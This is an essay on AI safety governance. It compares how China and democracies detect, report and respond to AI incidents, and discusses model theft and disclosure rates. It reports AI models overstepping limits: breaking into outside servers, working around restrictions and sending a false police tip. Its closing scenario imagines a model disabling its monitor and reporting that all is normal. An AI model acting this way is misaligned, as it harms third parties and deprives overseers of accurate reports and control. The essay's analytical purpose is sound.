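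Authoritarian rulers also have a selfish reason to be careful, because a model that ignores instructions threatens anyone whose power depends on being obeyed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Communist Party fears AI could escape human control, and therefore the Party's. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an Asia Research Institute commentary, argues that this instinct for self-preservation could lead the two countries to cooperate even without formal rules.

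Three American researchers found some support for this when they visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably oversee and correct AI systems. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured talks. But they had gone to make the case for such talks, and people who attend international forums may be more worried than those who set deadlines in Chinese laboratories.

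A ruler's fear of AI helps only if the ruler hears about the problem. Mao had good reason to want accurate harvest figures during the Great Leap Forward, but officials sent inflated ones. A ruler may also fear rivals and foreign enemies more than a model, and so give it control over weapons or surveillance sooner. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which suggests they aren't very afraid of it.

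An authoritarian government can act very quickly once it knows about an accident. It could order every data centre in the country to disconnect a model without waiting for a court or a vote. This would be an advantage in an emergency that lasted hours, but not if lower-level officials spent the first two days sending reassuring reports, as they did after Chernobyl.

### If the model is stolen

Drexel and Kelley warn that it is easy to steal or copy an advanced model and strip out its safety features. An authoritarian state could then run a more powerful model than its own engineers could build.

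The weights contain only part of what keeps a model safe. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a thief who copied the weights would get that training but could remove much of it by training the model further. The thief would have to rebuild the protections that run outside the model, which include programs that check what users ask and what the model does, staff who investigate suspicious activity, and network restrictions that limit which computers the model can reach.

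The thief might also lack the developer's knowledge. The people who trained the model know which tests it failed, what odd behaviour it showed and which fixes did not work. If they discovered a new flaw after the theft, they could warn their own customers but not a laboratory they didn't know about. Similarly, nobody had told Chernobyl's operators what went wrong at the Leningrad reactor.

Secrecy would make matters worse. A state that wanted to hide the theft would let few people work on the model, and those people could not ask foreign experts for help or publish what they found.

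There are good objections to this. Chinese companies build models only months behind the best American ones, so their engineers already know how to test and monitor such systems. Spies might steal the test results along with the weights. A cautious government might also suspect that its rival had planted something in the model, and examine it more carefully than it would a model of its own.

The problem can arise in democracies too. An American company that downloads a Chinese open model and runs it on its own computers has no access to the developer's monitoring, although it can read published warnings about the model. A democracy's intelligence agency could also steal a model. The accident record is weak evidence about these cases because reactors and submarines, unlike AI models, can't be copied quickly. The danger depends mainly on whether a system is run in secret and without its makers'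 help, and the record suggests that authoritarian states keep such secrets longer.

### China's rules and practice since 2025

Drexel and Kelley wrote in 2023, when there was less evidence to judge by than there is now, that much of China's AI law only kept companies obedient and competitive.

In September 2025, a standards body under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to Sheehan and Singer, it covers nearly thirty risks, including help with biological and nuclear weapons and loss of human control. It recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and that developers build "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. They also judged that Beijing still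 gave more weight to development than to risk.

A year later, TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might advance faster than people can foresee or control. It adds a long appendix on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and calls innovation the "first priority". A law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) explained that the framework has no legal force but that regulators can use it as a standard for judging companies.

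China's rules on incidents are also mostly advice so far. In September 2025 the same standards body issued guidelines for grading and responding to AI security incidents, and China's revised Cybersecurity Law puts no new binding duties on AI developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. On 3 November 2026 an official at the state planning agency said that the government would speed up AI legislation and that developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities themselves, as 凤凰网 reported. If the law makes this a duty, much will depend on the penalties, because a developer that loses its licence for an honest report will probably not report again.

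The authorities have enforced their rules on content more actively. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties for apps that failed to label AI-generated material properly. The industry ministry is building a safety benchmark for large models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its concerns as data leaks and false answers. A regulator can be strict about labelling, data leaks and false answers and still miss a model that evades its operators.

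China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad, though its official ties are unclear. It has influential members, including a former vice-minister, but it does not govern AI.

#### What Chinese developers disclose

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of safety commitments by early 2025. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) discusses a pledge of this kind, which proposed a system for testing models. Scott Singer thought the pledge showed a surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers. China Media Project welcomed the dialogue but warned against overlooking how differently China views AI and its strategic importance.

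Chinese AI developers have published few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine of those had one by release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

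Those figures may look worse than the situation is, because many of the models were probably minor or early versions that posed little danger, and the companies may have tested them privately. The count covers only Chinese companies, so it does not measure how much more American companies publish. Some Chinese test results come from other organisations. In November 2025, a think tank under the industry ministry published full results of its security tests on coding models for the first time, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

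Kelley asked in 2023 whether China's support for safety standards was "all for show". One test is whether companies give anything up. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot made its product worse at something customers might pay for, so this was more than show. But the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored only 33%. Moonshot then published the weights, which lets anyone try to train the missing knowledge back in.

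Other signs of change include a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, both listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, notes that the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai have recently stressed safety evaluation in public. But Concordia AI also reported in May 2026 that frontier models were getting better at resisting misuse while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that its measures of risk had risen severalfold. A Beijing organisation like Concordia AI can evidently publish alarming results about AI, though a warning about the industry in general is safer to publish than proof that a state laboratory hid an accident.

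### American disclosures and their gaps

The best-known AI accidents of 2026 happened at American companies. OpenAI disclosed that a model it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations of its Claude models and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems, for example by exploiting weak passwords. The 凤凰网 article includes both accounts and presents Chinese regulation as a response to such alarms.

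Three cases in 141,000 evaluations is one in 47,000. A developer with the same rate that checked only 5,000 evaluations would have had about a 10% chance of finding one, and a developer that didn't check would have had nothing to report. American AI developers may therefore look more dangerous than Chinese ones partly because they searched harder and published what they found, just as countries that look for laboratory infections find more of them.

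On 9 October 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a Claude model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times covered the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

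The police were right to complain. But part of the delay happened because Anthropic had not noticed what its model had done, and a freer press would not have helped with that. Once Anthropic disclosed the incident, the police could criticise it publicly and reporters could ask for details.

On 20 October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public.

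An American developer let outsiders see unflattering evidence, and they criticised it in print. A similar review of a leading Chinese developer would count heavily against Drexel and Kelley's argument. But METR's findings also undermine any assumption that American laboratories are safe. If an AI system is safe mainly because it is too weak to do much damage, its safety is little reassurance about the more powerful systems that developers plan to build.

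As Mills notes, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. But the incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries of them. A false tip to a police website would probably not count as a critical incident, so the public learned of one such tip only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

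Employees can also speak out before an incident. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Unlike the SARS whistle-blower Jiang Yanyong, they did not need a foreign magazine to publish it.

### Does the argument justify a race?

Drexel concludes that the United States should expand its lead over China as aggressively as it can. He acknowledges that safety advocates fear such a race, but replies that it is already under way and there is no better alternative. He also advises American diplomats to talk less about AI's risks, because developing countries suspect that safety rules are meant to hold them back.

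*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that people in the AI industry use talk of an arms race to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. It cites Drexel and Kelley's essay among the works that present rapid adoption of AI as a source of American advantage. That is a little unfair, since Drexel and Kelley also urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety efforts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted fear of China in advertisements and white papers. The companies stand to profit from that fear, but China could still be dangerous.

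The more serious problem is that Drexel and Kelley's own argument includes haste among the causes of accidents. If the United States speeds up to stay ahead, its laboratories will have less time for testing, and China may hurry more to catch up. A race would reduce the total risk only if it kept China from acquiring dangerous capabilities for long enough to outweigh both effects. The accident record cannot show whether it would, and it gives no reason to assume that a democracy in a hurry will be careful.

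Neither the Chinese nor the American government seems willing to slow down AI development. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recounts that Xi Jinping said at the September 2026 summit in Washington that AI must stay under human control, and that Donald Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China. Beijing's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Trump had called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". The two governments did agree to hold talks on AI's risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. That channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the Chinese leadership can only report what its own laboratories have told it.

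### One warning sign in three laboratories

Suppose a government laboratory is testing a model that will manage computer networks. Six weeks before launch, a junior engineer reads the logs and finds that the model had switched off a monitoring program to finish a task sooner, then reported that everything was normal. This may be a harmless bug, or the model may be learning to avoid supervision.

The table gives a plausible course of events in an authoritarian state, in a democracy's unclassified laboratory and in a democracy's secret programme. The times are invented.

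| Who learns of it | Authoritarian state | Democracy, unclassified | Democracy, secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Laboratory director | Week 2, as a minor software fault | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Responsible minister | Only if something goes wrong | Week 3 | Week 3, if the director thinks it serious |
| Legislators | Never | Month 2 | Month 3, a few with security clearance |
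| Other laboratories | After an accident, if then | Month 3 | Years later |
| Public | After a leak or a visible disaster | Month 3 | Decades later |

In the authoritarian state, the team leader has promised to meet the launch date and knows that the director has promised the ministry the same. The team leader reports the problem as a software fault, which is misleading but not strictly false. The director has no reason to ask further, and the minister hears that the project is on schedule. The engineer could write to the minister directly, but would be accusing two superiors of hiding something with only one log file as evidence.

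The democracy's unclassified laboratory has the same deadline, and its director may be just as keen to meet it. But the engineer can go to an inspector general, who investigates complaints inside a government agency, or to a member of the legislature. The director knows this, and that an inquiry could later publish every email, so passing the warning on is safer for the director than suppressing it. The dates in that column are still optimistic. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch told their managers in time, but the managers overruled them in a private call. California's incident law would not help either, since a state cannot regulate a federal laboratory.

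In the secret programme, the engineer can still complain to an inspector general or to a few legislators with clearance, but would risk prison for telling a reporter. Engineers at other laboratories who run a similar model do not hear about the problem. If the director decides that it is minor, the warning may go no further than it did in the authoritarian state. Similar secrecy kept Hanford's radioactive releases from the public for about four decades. The main difference from the authoritarian state is that the engineer can go to legislators, but they would have to understand a technical warning without showing it to an outside expert.

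The authoritarian state could do much better than the table suggests. If its leaders feared losing control of the model, they might put inspectors in the laboratory who reported only to them. The minister could then learn of a problem on day 2 and suspend the model in every laboratory on day 3, before officials in the democracy had met. China did something similar when it took mine inspection away from the provinces. But investigators now suspect that some of the central inspectors in Shanxi were corrupt. The leaders of an AI programme would likewise have nobody outside it to tell them if their own inspectors stopped doing their job.
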